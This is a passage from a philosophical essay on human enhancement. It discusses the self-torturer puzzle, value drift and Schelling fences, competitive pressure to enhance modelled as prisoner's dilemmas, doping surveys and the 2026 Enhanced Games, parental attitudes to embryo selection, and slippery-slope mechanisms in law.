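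Nobody has a formula for the value of enhancement. It might peak at 20 or at 90, or it might keep rising all the way, as people who hope to discard the biological brain believe. If it keeps rising, there would be no reason to stop. The example shows only that a best region can exist without a clear boundary, so the lack of a boundary is no evidence against a best region.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a more general point that needs no formula in *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016). If a hundred steps together do more harm than good, the average step does too, which means at least one must be bad on its own. Anyone who is sure that going from 50 to 100 would be a loss can therefore be sure that some step along the way is a mistake, even if they can't say which.

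### The self-torturer

That argument assumes that the effects of single steps add up to the effect of the series. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, describes a case that challenges this assumption. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it back. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he knows what the high settings feel like because he can try any of them at the start of each week before the dial returns to its place. At setting 1,000 the pain would be so bad that he would gladly give back all $10 million to be at 0 again.

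He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences run in a circle, so no table of values like the one above can represent them. Yet they don't seem unreasonable. The philosopher Stephen White gives an everyday example in *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015). White passes a doughnut shop on the way to his train, and no single doughnut would noticeably affect his weight, health or bank account.

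Most philosophers who discuss the case roughly agree that the man should take some of the money and stop before the pain gets bad. It is harder to explain why stopping would be rational, since wherever he stops, he would prefer the next setting.

Quinn's solution is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. According to standard decision theory, a rational person chooses afresh at each moment, taking whichever option then looks best. Quinn rejects this for someone whose plan was reasonable and correctly anticipated everything. Suppose the man plans to stop at 300. When he gets there, 301 looks better, but he knew it would when he made the plan. He has learned nothing new, so he has no reason to reconsider. A woman who decided at setting 20 to stop at 50 could refuse 51 for the same reason. If she later learned that 51 would also cure her migraines, she could reasonably reconsider.

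This solution works only for people who have a plan. White imagines a self-torturer who never makes one, assumes he will stop in time, takes the money every week, and ends up at 1,000 in terrible pain. He hasn't broken any plan, but he has surely made a mistake. A defender of Quinn might reply that his mistake was failing to plan. White answers with another man who makes no plan but does stop in time. If failing to plan was a mistake, this second man made it too, yet he avoided the serious error of going all the way to 1,000. That error must therefore be something other than failing to plan.

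White proposes judging the man by the plans he could reasonably have made, whether or not he made them. This suits gradual enhancement, because few societies have planned where to stop. On the figures in the table, a limit at 40, 50 or 60 would be reasonable. A society that drifted to 55 without a plan would still be within a limit it could reasonably have set. At 90 it would have passed all the reasonable limits, and it couldn't excuse itself by saying it had never adopted one.

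### Projects without a finishing line

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), doubt that a plan is necessary. Suppose a man plans to stop at setting 25, changes his mind when he gets there, and stops at 26. He has more money than he planned and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what was irrational about moving on. Michael Bratman had argued that someone who abandons his plan should expect to slide all the way to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person has no reason to expect this, because he knows that the last setting is unacceptable and can stop at 26 or later.

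Tenenbaum and Raffman compare the self-torturer to someone writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary to finish it, so on any Sunday afternoon the writer can read one more newspaper article without putting the book at risk. But if she always chooses the article, she will never finish the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this a vague project. It requires her to do enough work overall, and it permits her to work on particular occasions even when she would rather read. She can violate the requirement without making an irrational choice on any single afternoon, because the irrationality is in the pattern of her choices.

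The self-torturer has two projects: living a life fairly free of pain and making enough money. He is rational if he achieves both. He may stop at any acceptable setting, and he doesn't need to have chosen it beforehand. People often stop this way. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web usually goes back to work while there is enough time left, without calculating the last safe second.

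On this account, it matters whether a choice belongs to a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has back pain and is offered $100,000 to take a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He should accept, even if his pain is already at a level where a self-torturer would do well to stop. The injection is a one-off, so it doesn't endanger his hope of a life without much pain. Similarly, a patient could accept a final upgrade to her implant even if another person would be right to refuse the same upgrade as one of fifty.

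Chappell thinks this gets people's interests wrong, because pain is bad whatever we call it, and the harm increases by degrees as the pain does. Suppose that 19 units of pain is still clearly a "relatively pain-free life" and 25 units clearly isn't. If the man cares about having such a life, he should mind going from 19 to 25 more than going from 0 to 19, which would be absurd. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell raises a similar doubt about the book. He finds it strange that a writer would aim for some vague level of "good enough".

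Elson argues that the puzzle is a sorites after all. The first turn of the dial is clearly worth $10,000 and the last clearly isn't, so the turns stop being worth it at some vague point in between. "Every turn is worth the money" is therefore a false tolerance premise. Under ordinary decision theory, the man should stop where the extra pain begins to outweigh the extra money, rather than go to 1,000. Since that point is vague, he should simply pick a setting in the borderline zone. His situation would then be the same as that of the woman with a peak at 50.

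Asgeirsson objects that people accept the claims about middling piles of sand only because they follow from earlier claims, whereas the self-torturer can check each step separately. At setting 700, he can see that the next step brings $10,000 and feels no different. So we can't reject the premise without rejecting the description of the case. Elson partly concedes this, saying that if the increases really are imperceptible, they are a problem for every theory, since pain is bad only because of how it feels.

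It isn't clear that the differences between neighbouring settings could be imperceptible in the relevant sense. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine the man trying the settings many times in different orders and describing the pain each time. He might call one setting "moderately painful" on 3.7% of occasions and the next one on 4%. Since the first and last settings feel very different, some neighbouring settings must differ in this way, and he should treat the difference as evidence that the higher setting hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels now, not about what he would say on other occasions.

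That reply is plausible for pain but seems much weaker for most of the losses that worry critics of enhancement. If a woman slowly loses the ability to follow her unenhanced sister's conversation, the loss matters even if she never feels it happening, and her sister may notice it first. The effects of small steps can add up unfelt, so gradual enhancement is usually more like the first example, where ordinary decision theory already recommends a stop, than like Quinn's case.

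If preferences are circular, there are still several ways to defend stopping. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore even grants that each advance would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he always ought to advance. These philosophers disagree about why the self-torturer may stop, but none thinks he has to go on to setting 1,000.

### Steps that carry a risk

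Tenenbaum and Raffman also give a case that doesn't depend on imperceptible differences. Suppose each cigarette has the same very small chance of causing cancer. If each also gives the same pleasure, the thousandth offers the same balance of pleasure and risk as the first. According to standard theory, someone with stable preferences should then either smoke every cigarette or never start. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is clearly rational to smoke a few and then quit.

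Every operation might carry the same small chance of destroying the patient's mind, but she may have more to lose as she goes on. Suppose each step has a 98% chance of adding 1 to her gains and a 2% chance of destroying them all. At setting *k*, the expected benefit of another step is 0.98 and the expected loss is 0.02 × *k*. The two are equal when *k* is 49, so she should stop at about that point, even though the chance of failure hasn't changed. Standard theory has trouble finding a stopping point only if she would lose the same amount from a failure at every setting.

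### When the step changes the chooser

Someone who moves up the slider may come to want different things, which makes stopping harder for them than for the self-torturer, who wants the same things at setting 900 as he did at setting 0.

In the 2012 post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines someone offering Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. The next offer is $1 million for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. This seems like a good deal, since he would still be extremely peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity. But each time he takes a pill, he gets the same offer again.

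Suppose Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5% less reluctant to kill, so he takes five pills that each lower his reluctance by one percentage point. When he considers a sixth, he has only 95% of his original reluctance and is comfortable with going down to 90%. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and so on, until he is killing people. Each decision is faithful to the values he holds when he makes it, but the original Gandhi would never have agreed to the whole series.

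A second worked example shows how early the danger can begin. Suppose each step up the slider brings a woman a new benefit worth 0.95 and does some damage to an old value, such as her closeness to unenhanced people. At setting 0 she counts the damage from one step as 1. Each step also makes her care slightly less about the old value, so at setting *k* she gives it a weight of only 1 − *k*/100. The next step is then worth the following to her:

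0.95 − (1 − *k*/100) = *k*/100 − 0.05

At setting 0 the result is −0.05, so she refuses. At setting 5 it is 0, and she doesn't mind either way. At setting 6 it is +0.01, so she accepts. Each further step is worth slightly more to her than the one before, so she accepts them all, up to the last, which she values at +0.94.

In the first example, there was no sharp boundary around the best setting, and missing it by ten steps made the result only slightly worse. Here there is a real threshold, and it comes very early. At setting 6, the woman's own values will no longer lead her to stop, even though she still has 94% of her concern for the old value and her friends would probably say that she hadn't changed.

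The hundred steps bring benefits of 95 and do damage of 100, so the whole series is a loss of 5 by the values she had at the start. If we instead count each step as she values it when she takes it, the total is a gain of 44.5. She hasn't made an arithmetic error. The totals differ because the same damage counts for less in the second.

Since she refuses the first step, something else would have to move her past the threshold, such as money or treatment for an illness. An employer could make each of the first six steps worth taking by paying her the equivalent of 0.06 per step. The payments would total 0.36, and he would never have to pay her again. If she looked ahead, she would see that accepting them would lead to a loss of 5 by her present values, and she would refuse even the first payment unless she could be sure of stopping in time.

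### Fences

Alexander's remedy is a *Schelling fence*. The economist Thomas Schelling studied points that people settle on without discussion because those points stand out, such as a round number or a river on a map. A Schelling fence is a point of this kind that someone commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could leave everything he treasured with a friend, who would destroy it if he took a sixth pill.

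Gandhi's choice of five pills matters less than how he enforces that limit. After five pills he will want to move the fence to 90%. An oath works only if the pills leave his respect for oaths intact. The friend is a better safeguard because the friend isn't taking the pills, and Bostrom's proposal to let trusted people reverse a change has the same advantage.

A fence can also help someone whose long-term values aren't changing. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening when he has work the next day. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, and losing ten minutes of sleep hardly matters. The same is true at 12:10. If he has committed himself to stopping at midnight, his choice then is between stopping and giving up the only limit he believes in, which would probably mean playing all night. A limit of 12:10 would work less well, because 12:10 is no more special than 12:20.

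This resembles Bratman's argument that anyone who abandons his plan will slide to the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman have a good answer for the self-torturer, who still hates pain at setting 26 and can stop there. Their answer is less convincing for Gandhi, because taking the sixth pill removes some of the reluctance that would have made him refuse the seventh. Keeping to an arbitrary limit is therefore more important when the steps change what a person wants, and most important when she can't tell where her threshold is. In the second example, a limit at 3 would leave some margin for error, but a limit at 10 would be useless unless someone else enforced it.

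It is less obvious that the earlier self has a right to bind the later one. Gandhi's case is easy because murder harms other people, who have a claim on him whatever he comes to want. Suppose instead that a woman at setting 0 loves poetry and arranges for a friend to destroy her savings if she ever comes to prefer mathematics. If the later woman objects, it is hard to say she is wrong. A precommitment may be rational by the values of the person who makes it and still be unfair to the person who has to live with it. The case for a fence is stronger if it protects other people, or if it only delays the next step long enough for the person to consult someone who hasn't taken it.

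### A reasonable line and an effective one

A society that wants to stop needs a line that many people will keep to. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Which Slopes Are Slippery*, distinguishes whether a line is reasonable from whether it is effective. It is reasonable if there is a decent argument for drawing it, and effective if people will be able to defend it, given how they think and how their society works.

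A reasonable line doesn't have to mark a difference between the two cases on either side of it. The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, whose example Asgeirsson recounts, imagines a row of defendants who are alike except that each has waited one day longer for trial than the one before. The law requires prosecution "within a reasonable time". One day never seems to matter, but somewhere in the row a court will have to try one defendant and release the next. The need to protect people from very long delays justifies that release, since courts can't protect them without drawing a line somewhere, even though nothing special about the second defendant's case sets it apart from the first.

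Replacing the phrase with an exact number of days would make the law more predictable. Endicott points out that an exact number can be arbitrary in another way, because it may not reflect the reasons for having the law. A rule limiting brain implants to 200 electrodes would be easy to check, but it would have denied the man with ALS the 256 electrodes that let him speak.

A line's effectiveness depends partly on whether it is easy to see and whether people expect one another to defend it. Alexander gives the example of a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1% of the population. The other 49% are atheists who would like to ban religion. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists, Sikhs and Jains might not object when the government bans them. But then only 48% of the population belongs to a legal religion, and the atheists can outvote them. "No bans at all" is a crude line that protects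 even the religions she dislikes, but it is the one that all fifty-one groups can expect each other to support.

A line can be reasonable without being effective, even when only one person is involved, as the second worked example shows. At setting 0 the woman has a good argument for a fence at 3, but by setting 6 she no longer finds it persuasive. If she wants the fence to hold, it can't depend on her continuing to find it reasonable.

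A line can also be effective without being the most reasonable one. In the first example, the best place to stop is 50, which looks like its neighbours. Suppose that setting 30 is easy to recognise, perhaps because it is the last one that doesn't require surgery, and that people would certainly keep to a limit there. They would get a value of 21 rather than 25. Suppose also that if they chose 50 and the limit failed, they would slide to 100, where the value is 0. If the limit at 50 has a probability *p* of holding, its expected value is 25 × *p*. So people do better to stop at 30 if *p* is less than 84%, even though every step from 30 to 50 would have been an improvement.

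## How strongly competitors push one another to enhance

Whether people keep to a limit depends partly on what they can gain by crossing it. Someone who refuses an upgrade that would only make her life slightly better loses very little, but she may lose her career if she refuses one that her rivals can use to take her customers. The pressure to enhance will therefore vary between enhancements.

### Two rivals and one step

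Take the implant that lets a lawyer manage on four hours of sleep, and suppose a town has only two lawyers. Three quantities matter to each of them:

- *a* is what the implant is worth to its owner whatever the other lawyer does, for example because she has free evenings.
- *c* is what it costs her, including the operation and the sleep she used to enjoy.
- *p* is the positional advantage: what she gains by having the implant when her rival has none, and what he loses.

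With *a* = 1, *c* = 2 and *p* = 3, she can expect the following:

| | Her rival gets the implant | Her rival does without |
|---|---|---|
| She gets the implant | −1 | +2 |
| She does without | −3 | 0 |

If her rival doesn't get the implant, getting it takes her from 0 to +2. If he does, it takes her from −3 to −1. Either way, she gains 2, which is *a* − *c* + *p*. He reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma they both get the implant and end up at −1, although they could have stayed at 0.

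The trap needs two conditions. Each person must gain by taking the step, so *a* − *c* + *p* must be above zero, and everyone must end up worse off if they all take it, so *c* must be greater than *a*. If free evenings were worth 3 rather than 1, both lawyers would end up at +1, and their rivalry would only push them to buy something worth having. If the advantage were 0.5 rather than 3, a lone buyer would end up at −0.5, so neither would buy. Showing that people compete, or that an enhancement gives them an edge, is therefore not enough to show that they are in a trap.

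The lawyers' choices also depend on what they believe the implant will do. Suppose one of them thinks it has a one in ten chance of bringing an advantage of 20 and otherwise brings none. Her expected advantage is 2, so *a* − *c* + *p* is +1 and she buys the implant, even though it will probably do nothing for her practice.

The table assumes that the leader gains exactly what the other lawyer loses. If being ahead were worth only 0.5, while being left behind still meant a loss of 3, a lawyer who bought an implant alone would end up at −0.5, so she would do without one as long as her rival did. Once he had one, though, getting one too would move her from −3 to −1. A believable promise from her rival not to buy would therefore be enough to keep them both at 0. In the original version it isn't enough, because she gains by buying even if she trusts him completely. As the technology spreads, the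 implant is always worth 2 to her in the original version, while in the second the pressure on her begins only when he buys.

### How far past the best setting

A race rarely ends after one step. In the earlier example of a value curve that peaks at setting 50, moving up one step from setting *k* changes a person's value by 0.99 − *k*/50. A person with no rivals stops at 50, where the change becomes negative, but one with rivals continues until the loss from a step exceeds the advantage *p* it brings.

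| Advantage *p* from each step | Where the race stops | Value there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 24.75 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 18.75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

With *p* = 0.5, the step from 74 to 75 brings a loss of 0.49 and an advantage of 0.5, so people take it. The next step would bring a loss of 0.51, so they stop. Their rivals reason the same way, so they all reach 75 together and nobody keeps the advantage.

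In general the race stops at 50 + 50*p*, and each person loses 25*p*² compared with the peak. Doubling the advantage quadruples the loss, so weak competition is almost harmless on this curve, but strong competition can wipe out all the gains from enhancement. Competition can even help when people are below setting 50. If they were too timid to go past 20, an ambitious rival would push them towards the peak.

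In the table, every step brings the same advantage, which is unlikely in practice. Lawyers who already work around the clock have no more hours to add, so for them the advantage would shrink. The advantage could grow in contests where a tiny lead is enough to win the whole prize.

### Enhancements that go out of date

Both lawyers can buy the same implant at any time, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, considers people who can't catch up. He asks what would happen if enhancements improved as quickly as consumer electronics, so that an excellent one looked clunky after five years and might not work after ten.

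Some people could replace an older enhancement with a newer one, such as a better drug or exoskeleton. But a person whose parents selected or altered her as an embryo cannot have that done again. Some implants may have to go in during early childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them, which is why audiologists recommend that children born deaf receive cochlear implants as early as possible. Surgery on adults can leave scar tissue that rules out a later model. Some people will also spend all their savings on their first enhancement and be unable to afford a replacement.

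Sparrow calls the result an "enhanced rat race". People now spend perhaps twenty or thirty years at their peak relative to others. In his scenario, that shrinks to two or three years in their early twenties, which they spend working furiously before younger people overtake them. Longer lives would make this worse by adding years of being out of date. Parents would also face a dilemma, because the longer they wait, the better the enhancement their child gets, but if they wait too long, the child gets none.

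An out-of-date enhancement can even leave someone worse off than if they had never been enhanced. Sparrow imagines a person who never learned to read because an implant connected her directly to the internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and she can no longer find batteries, she can neither use the implant nor read.

McKibben's arms race began with parents who wanted their children to be ahead, but Sparrow's can occur without that motive. A mother may want only a good memory and a long life for her daughter, but the daughter will still have to compete for work with people who have better versions of these enhancements. Sparrow thinks it could be rational to take such an enhancement where it is available and also to prefer a world where nobody can get it.

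The argument depends heavily on how quickly enhancements improve. Sparrow says that if people could enjoy an enhancement for three or four decades before younger people outcompeted them, the eventual disadvantage might be acceptable, because it would resemble ordinary ageing. The weak transhumanists' timetable of one moderate step per generation would probably meet that condition.

There is also a problem with the arithmetic. Suppose everyone works for forty years and has the newest enhancement for the first three. If every positional gain comes at someone else's expense, then at any time the gains of the newest workers equal the losses of everyone else. Everyone starts among the newest workers and later joins the rest, so over a whole career the gains and losses cancel out, leaving each person with whatever the enhancement is worth in itself. The newest workers are also fewer than a tenth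 of the workforce, so they can't fill all the good jobs.

Sparrow's case must therefore depend on costs that don't cancel out, and he describes some. People would work harder than they want to during the good years. They would regret not having waited for a better model and feel ashamed beside younger colleagues. He also cites research suggesting that inequality puts stress on the people at the top as well as those at the bottom. These costs are plausible, but to support his case, they must outweigh the benefit of decades with better health or memory, and Sparrow leaves that to be judged case by case.

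### Benefits that don't depend on rank

Rivalry over the protective genes that Bailey imagined does no harm. In the model, immunity to cancer has a large *a* and almost no *p*. For immunity to infectious diseases, *p* might even be negative, because an unprotected person is safer when everyone around her is protected.

Intelligence is harder to classify. It helps people win university places that others then miss out on, but it also helps them understand their own lives and avoid mistakes. It can benefit other people too. Allen Buchanan, whom Sparrow discusses, points out that some enhancements are worth more to each person when others also have them.

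We can add this to the model as *e*, the benefit that one person's step brings to the other. With *e* = 1.5 and the other figures unchanged, each lawyer is still better off getting the implant, whatever the other does. But they now end up at +0.5 each rather than −1, so both are better off than if neither had got it. Something similar may already happen in education, where students compete for degrees partly to get ahead, and everyone benefits from having more doctors and engineers.

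Sparrow has two replies. First, people with different generations of an enhancement may be unable to benefit from one another's enhancements, just as an old computer can't open new files. Second, once their basic needs are met, people seem to care at least as much about their position relative to others as about what they have. His evidence is that rising average incomes in rich countries haven't made people correspondingly happier, though he acknowledges that researchers dispute this.

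If he is right about status, *p* will be large even for enhancements that look purely beneficial. A person who expects to live to 110 may resent a neighbour who expects to live to 150. Even so, she would presumably prefer this to living to 80 without that resentment, because envy would have to be very strong to outweigh thirty extra years.

### What athletes do

In sport, *p* is almost the whole reward. If a drug made every sprinter 5% faster, the same people would win the same medals. Athletes who dope can be banned, and some of the drugs are dangerous. If the model holds anywhere, it should hold in sport, where it predicts that many athletes will dope despite these risks.

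Few athletes will admit to a stranger that they dope, so researchers use surveys in which nobody can tell whether any one athlete admitted it. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) explains one such method. An athlete thinks of someone whose birthday she knows. If the birthday falls in the first ten days of a month, she answers whether it is in the first half of the year. Otherwise she answers whether she knowingly doped in the past twelve months. The researchers see only a "yes" or a "no", not which question she answered.

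They can still estimate the overall rate. Suppose 900 athletes take part and 420 answer "yes". About 300 will have answered the birthday question, and about half of those, 150, will have said "yes". That leaves 270 "yes" answers from the 600 athletes who got the doping question, or 45%.

The best-known survey of this kind covered 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Official tests at the same events were positive for only 0.5% and 3.6%, according to *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports*, a recent review. The survey and the tests measure slightly different things, because an athlete who doped in the spring could be clean by the summer.

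These estimates may be too high. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a second method used at the same events. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. This method produced doping estimates of 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. Most other studies of elite athletes also find rates between 0 and 25%.

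Ulrich and colleagues reply that the second method put the use of vitamins and other supplements at the Pan-Arab Games at 8.6%, when other research suggests about 70%. They suspect that athletes miscounted because they had to add up the true statements in their heads. Allowing for this, they estimate from the same answers that at least 36.7% and 39.9% doped. The supplement figure is a good reason to distrust the lower estimates, but it doesn't show that the higher ones are exact. Their defenders claim only "at least" 30% and 45%.

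The estimates imply that between about one in ten and three in five athletes doped. In the simple model, identical rivals would all dope or all refrain, so real athletes must differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Some may be strongly averse to cheating itself.

It is less clear that competition explains the doping. An athlete who dopes to recover from an injury gives the same survey answer as one who dopes because her rivals do. Ulrich and colleagues suggest that other studies found less doping because they covered less competitive events, which would fit the model, but those studies also used different methods. The survey in *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in the sports that officials consider high-risk, possibly because officials test athletes in those sports most often.

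The pressure to enhance could be either weaker or stronger outside sport. Rank matters much less in most jobs, since a surgeon with steadier hands helps her patients even if every other surgeon has them too. But athletes dope despite a ban, and a legal enhancement might spread further.

### A competition without the ban

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, let athletes use any performance-enhancing drug that American regulators had approved, under medical supervision. First place in each event paid $250,000, and beating a world record paid another $1 million. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reports in *Rekord wird nicht anerkannt* that, according to the organisers, 38 of the 42 athletes doped for eight weeks.

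Only one of them, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, against a record of 20.88, according to Outlook India's *Enhanced Games 2026* (2026). His $1 million bonus is a good example of a large *p*, because he earned it for being 0.07 seconds, or about 0.3%, faster. It is hard to say how much the drugs contributed, because the organisers also allowed a type of swimsuit that mainstream swimming has banned since 2010, as SRF notes.

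Three of the winners said they had taken nothing. One of them, Fred Kerley, won the men's 100 metres in 9.97 seconds. That was well short of his personal best of 9.76 and would have put him last in the Olympic final two years earlier, as Mata (2026), in *Enhanced Games 2026*, points out. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026) attributes these wins mainly to age, since most of the undoped winners' opponents were older. It also reports 21 personal bests by 13 athletes, set on average 6.4 years after their previous ones, which suggests that the drugs did help. (Outlook India gives 14 personal bests by 12 athletes.)

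Athletes at the event chose for themselves whether to dope, the fields were small and uneven, and people who object to doping were unlikely to sign up. The fact that 38 of 42 doped is therefore weak evidence of what athletes in general would do if the rules changed. Some undoped athletes still won, which shows that an enhancement can matter less than ordinary differences between people. Someone who sees rivals taking an enhancement may overestimate what she would lose by refusing it.

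All of this evidence concerns moderate enhancement. A swimmer who is 0.3% faster than the best undoped human is "just beyond" the human range in Agar's sense, and talented people who refuse the drugs can still compete with him. If radical enhancement produced swimmers who were twice as fast, people who refused it could no longer compete, and we can't tell from the doping figures how many would give up the sport rather than enhance.

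### What parents say they would do

A direct way to test competitive pressure is to change people's beliefs about their rivals and measure whether those people then act differently. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) came close to this with a survey of 6,823 Americans. Each person considered one of three services that might help a child get into one of the top 100 colleges: choosing among embryos by their genes, editing an embryo's genes, or a course for the SAT, the college admissions test. The researchers asked everyone to assume that the service was free and would raise the child's chance of admission from 3% to 5%. Those considering a genetic service also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already using IVF.

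The researchers told a random half of the participants that one in ten people in their situation used the service, and told the other half that nine in ten did. On average, people were 43% likely to choose among embryos, 34% likely to edit genes and 69% likely to book the course. Being told nine in ten rather than one in ten raised these figures by 5, 4 and 4 percentage points.

The effect is real but small. Reported use rose by 80 points between the two groups, while willingness to choose among embryos rose by 5, or about one point for every sixteen. If people acted on their answers, an event that directly persuaded another 10% of parents would lead a further 0.6% to follow their example, and then a few hundredths of a per cent more, for a total of about 10.7%. For use to keep growing on its own, each new user would have to bring in at least one more.

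The survey measures only how much the pressure grows as others join in, so it doesn't show that *p* is small. In the original version of the lawyers' problem, the implant was worth the same amount to one lawyer whether or not her rival had one, so telling her about his implant would have changed nothing, even though the pressure on her was strong. Part of the 43% may already come from parents who want their child to be ahead.

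The question also didn't make clear how competitive the situation was. Participants heard that the service raised a child's chance to 5%, however many others used it. But if the colleges have places for only 3% of students, nine in ten students can't all have a 5% chance. Suppose instead that screening always multiplies a child's chance by five-thirds. When one family in ten uses it, their children have a chance of about 4.7% and everyone else's have 2.8%. When nine in ten use it, their children have about 3.1% and the rest have 1.9%. Most families have then gone to some trouble for about the same chance they would have had if nobody used screening. If participants had seen those figures, their answers might have depended more on what others did.

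People can also follow others without competing with them. If nine in ten parents use a service, that suggests it is safe and that the neighbours won't disapprove. Americans came to support IVF even though no one had to use it to keep up with other people's children. Meyer and colleagues mention that most Americans objected to it in a 1969 poll, but that over 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth.

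*Singaporean attitudes to cognitive enhancement* (Haining, Toh and colleagues, 2025) put similar questions to 1,438 people in Singapore, all of whom were told that one in ten people used the service. On average, they said they were 57% likely to choose among embryos, 14 points above the American average. The researchers suggest that this reflects the importance of education in Singapore. But if Singaporeans cared more about university places, they should also be keener on test preparation, and the two countries' averages for that were nearly the same, at 71% and 69%. So attitudes to genetic technology probably explain part of the difference.

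Another American survey, cited in the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, found that 72–77% approved of choosing embryos for health but only 30–36% approved of choosing them for other traits. People seem to approve most of the uses where rank matters least, which is some evidence against rivalry being the main attraction. However, people may be more willing to endorse having a healthy child than to admit that they want a child who does better than others.

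All these surveys asked about hypothetical choices, involving either embryos that the parents could have conceived by chance or small changes in a child's prospects. They don't show whether a parent who would accept a two-percentage-point increase in her child's chance of getting into college would also want a child whose mind she could never understand.

### What armies expect

*Human Augmentation* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2021), a joint study by a British and a German defence planning office, warned that countries may have to use augmentation or "risk surrendering influence, prosperity and security to those who will". The planners believed that potential adversaries were already developing it and would not follow the same ethical and legal rules, and they saw a danger of a new arms race. In a blog post about the study, Britain's Strategic Command (2021) compared augmentation with cyber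 warfare, where those who use the technology have an advantage over those who "cannot or will not".

The lawyer who buys an implant that probably won't work reasons this way. A country that thinks its rivals may soon have better soldiers has a reason to start its own programme, which its rivals can then observe. Several countries could end up in a race that none of them wanted, over a technology that never gives any of them much of an advantage.

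The study is weak evidence of a real advantage because the planners didn't measure anything. They imagined a range of futures up to 2050 and asked what strengths and threats each would bring. The study carries a disclaimer that its content isn't official policy in either country. Sparrow observes that people often call a technology inevitable shortly before asking for money to develop it, and the planners recommend more research.

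The planners' practical advice is also less dramatic than their warning. They think genetic changes and brain interfaces could be the most transformative technologies, but consider them immature. They expect large gains at low cost from understanding individual soldiers' sleep, food and hydration. An army that followed this advice would first move its soldiers towards the healthy end of the normal range, which hardly counts as moving up the slider. Still, the planners want governments to be ready in case brain interfaces improve quickly, and a rival may feel it has to match that readiness.

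### People who stay out

Sparrow argues that a community's preferences can stop a technology from spreading even when the technology offers a competitive advantage. He points to a well-documented history of societies that could have developed or used a technology and didn't. Some communities have also refused technologies for generations while their neighbours adopted them, and have still grown.

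The Amish of North America, the usual example, restrict cars, mains electricity and much else, yet their numbers have risen for decades because they have large families and most of their children stay. The Hutterites, Bostrom's example of a culture that spreads through large families, live communally but farm with modern machinery. Both groups choose which technologies to use.

Suppose each couple in such a community has six surviving children and five of them stay. The community then grows by a factor of 2.5 every generation, so 10,000 people become almost a million after five generations. Its neighbours may be richer throughout, but they haven't displaced it.

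In the model's terms, these communities have made *p* small for their members. An Amish farmer doesn't lose standing when a neighbour outside the community buys a faster car, because the people whose respect he wants don't have one either. He competes with outsiders in only a few markets, and in some, such as furniture, outside customers may even prefer the old methods. People who refused memory implants might protect themselves in the same way if they mostly worked for and married one another.

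The comparison is limited because communities like these live inside countries that haven't opted out, and they depend on outside customers and on a state whose police and army use modern equipment. Tokugawa Japan had no such protector when the American steamships arrived, and a whole country that refused enhancement wouldn't have one either.

The Amish have also lived so far among ordinary humans, who have better tools but much the same minds and regard them as fellow citizens with equal rights. Nobody knows how a community at setting 5 would fare among neighbours at setting 90. It might do well if those neighbours were tolerant and had no use for its land. But it would depend on their goodwill, and they might become less willing to give it room if it had a high birth rate.

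## Whether lines without a natural boundary hold

A community that sets a limit can't make later voters, judges and doctors keep it. They may want to go one setting further, or may find that doing so has become cheap. Even a reasonable limit may therefore stop being effective, in Williams's terms.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) studies how a decision that someone might welcome can make others more likely to bring about an outcome that person opposes. His examples mostly concern guns, cameras and drugs, but the same mechanisms could lead people from small enhancements to larger ones.

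### How one decision leads to the next

A first step can make the next one cheaper. Suppose a government proposes to build clinics that fit memory implants. Using the vote shares from Volokh's example of street cameras, 20% of voters want no clinics, 20% want them for patients only, and 60% want them for healthy people too. Of those who want clinics, 30% still vote against building them because of the expense. A proposal needs 55% of the vote to pass.

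| Proposal | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build clinics for everyone | 42% | Fails |
| Build clinics for patients only | 56% | Passes |
| Open the existing clinics to everyone | 60% | Passes |

No one changed their mind about implants for healthy people between the first vote and the last. But once the clinics existed, the 18% of voters who had objected only to the expense no longer had a reason to object. The 14% who had voted for clinics that would treat only patients had helped bring about the result they liked least.

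Surgeons also make fewer mistakes after operating on thousands of patients, which may win over voters who had worried about the risk to healthy people. Volokh mentions two defences. A constitution can forbid the later step, or the government can make it expensive in advance, for instance by buying cameras that don't work with face-recognition software. A health service could similarly buy implants whose hardware can't raise memory above the normal range.

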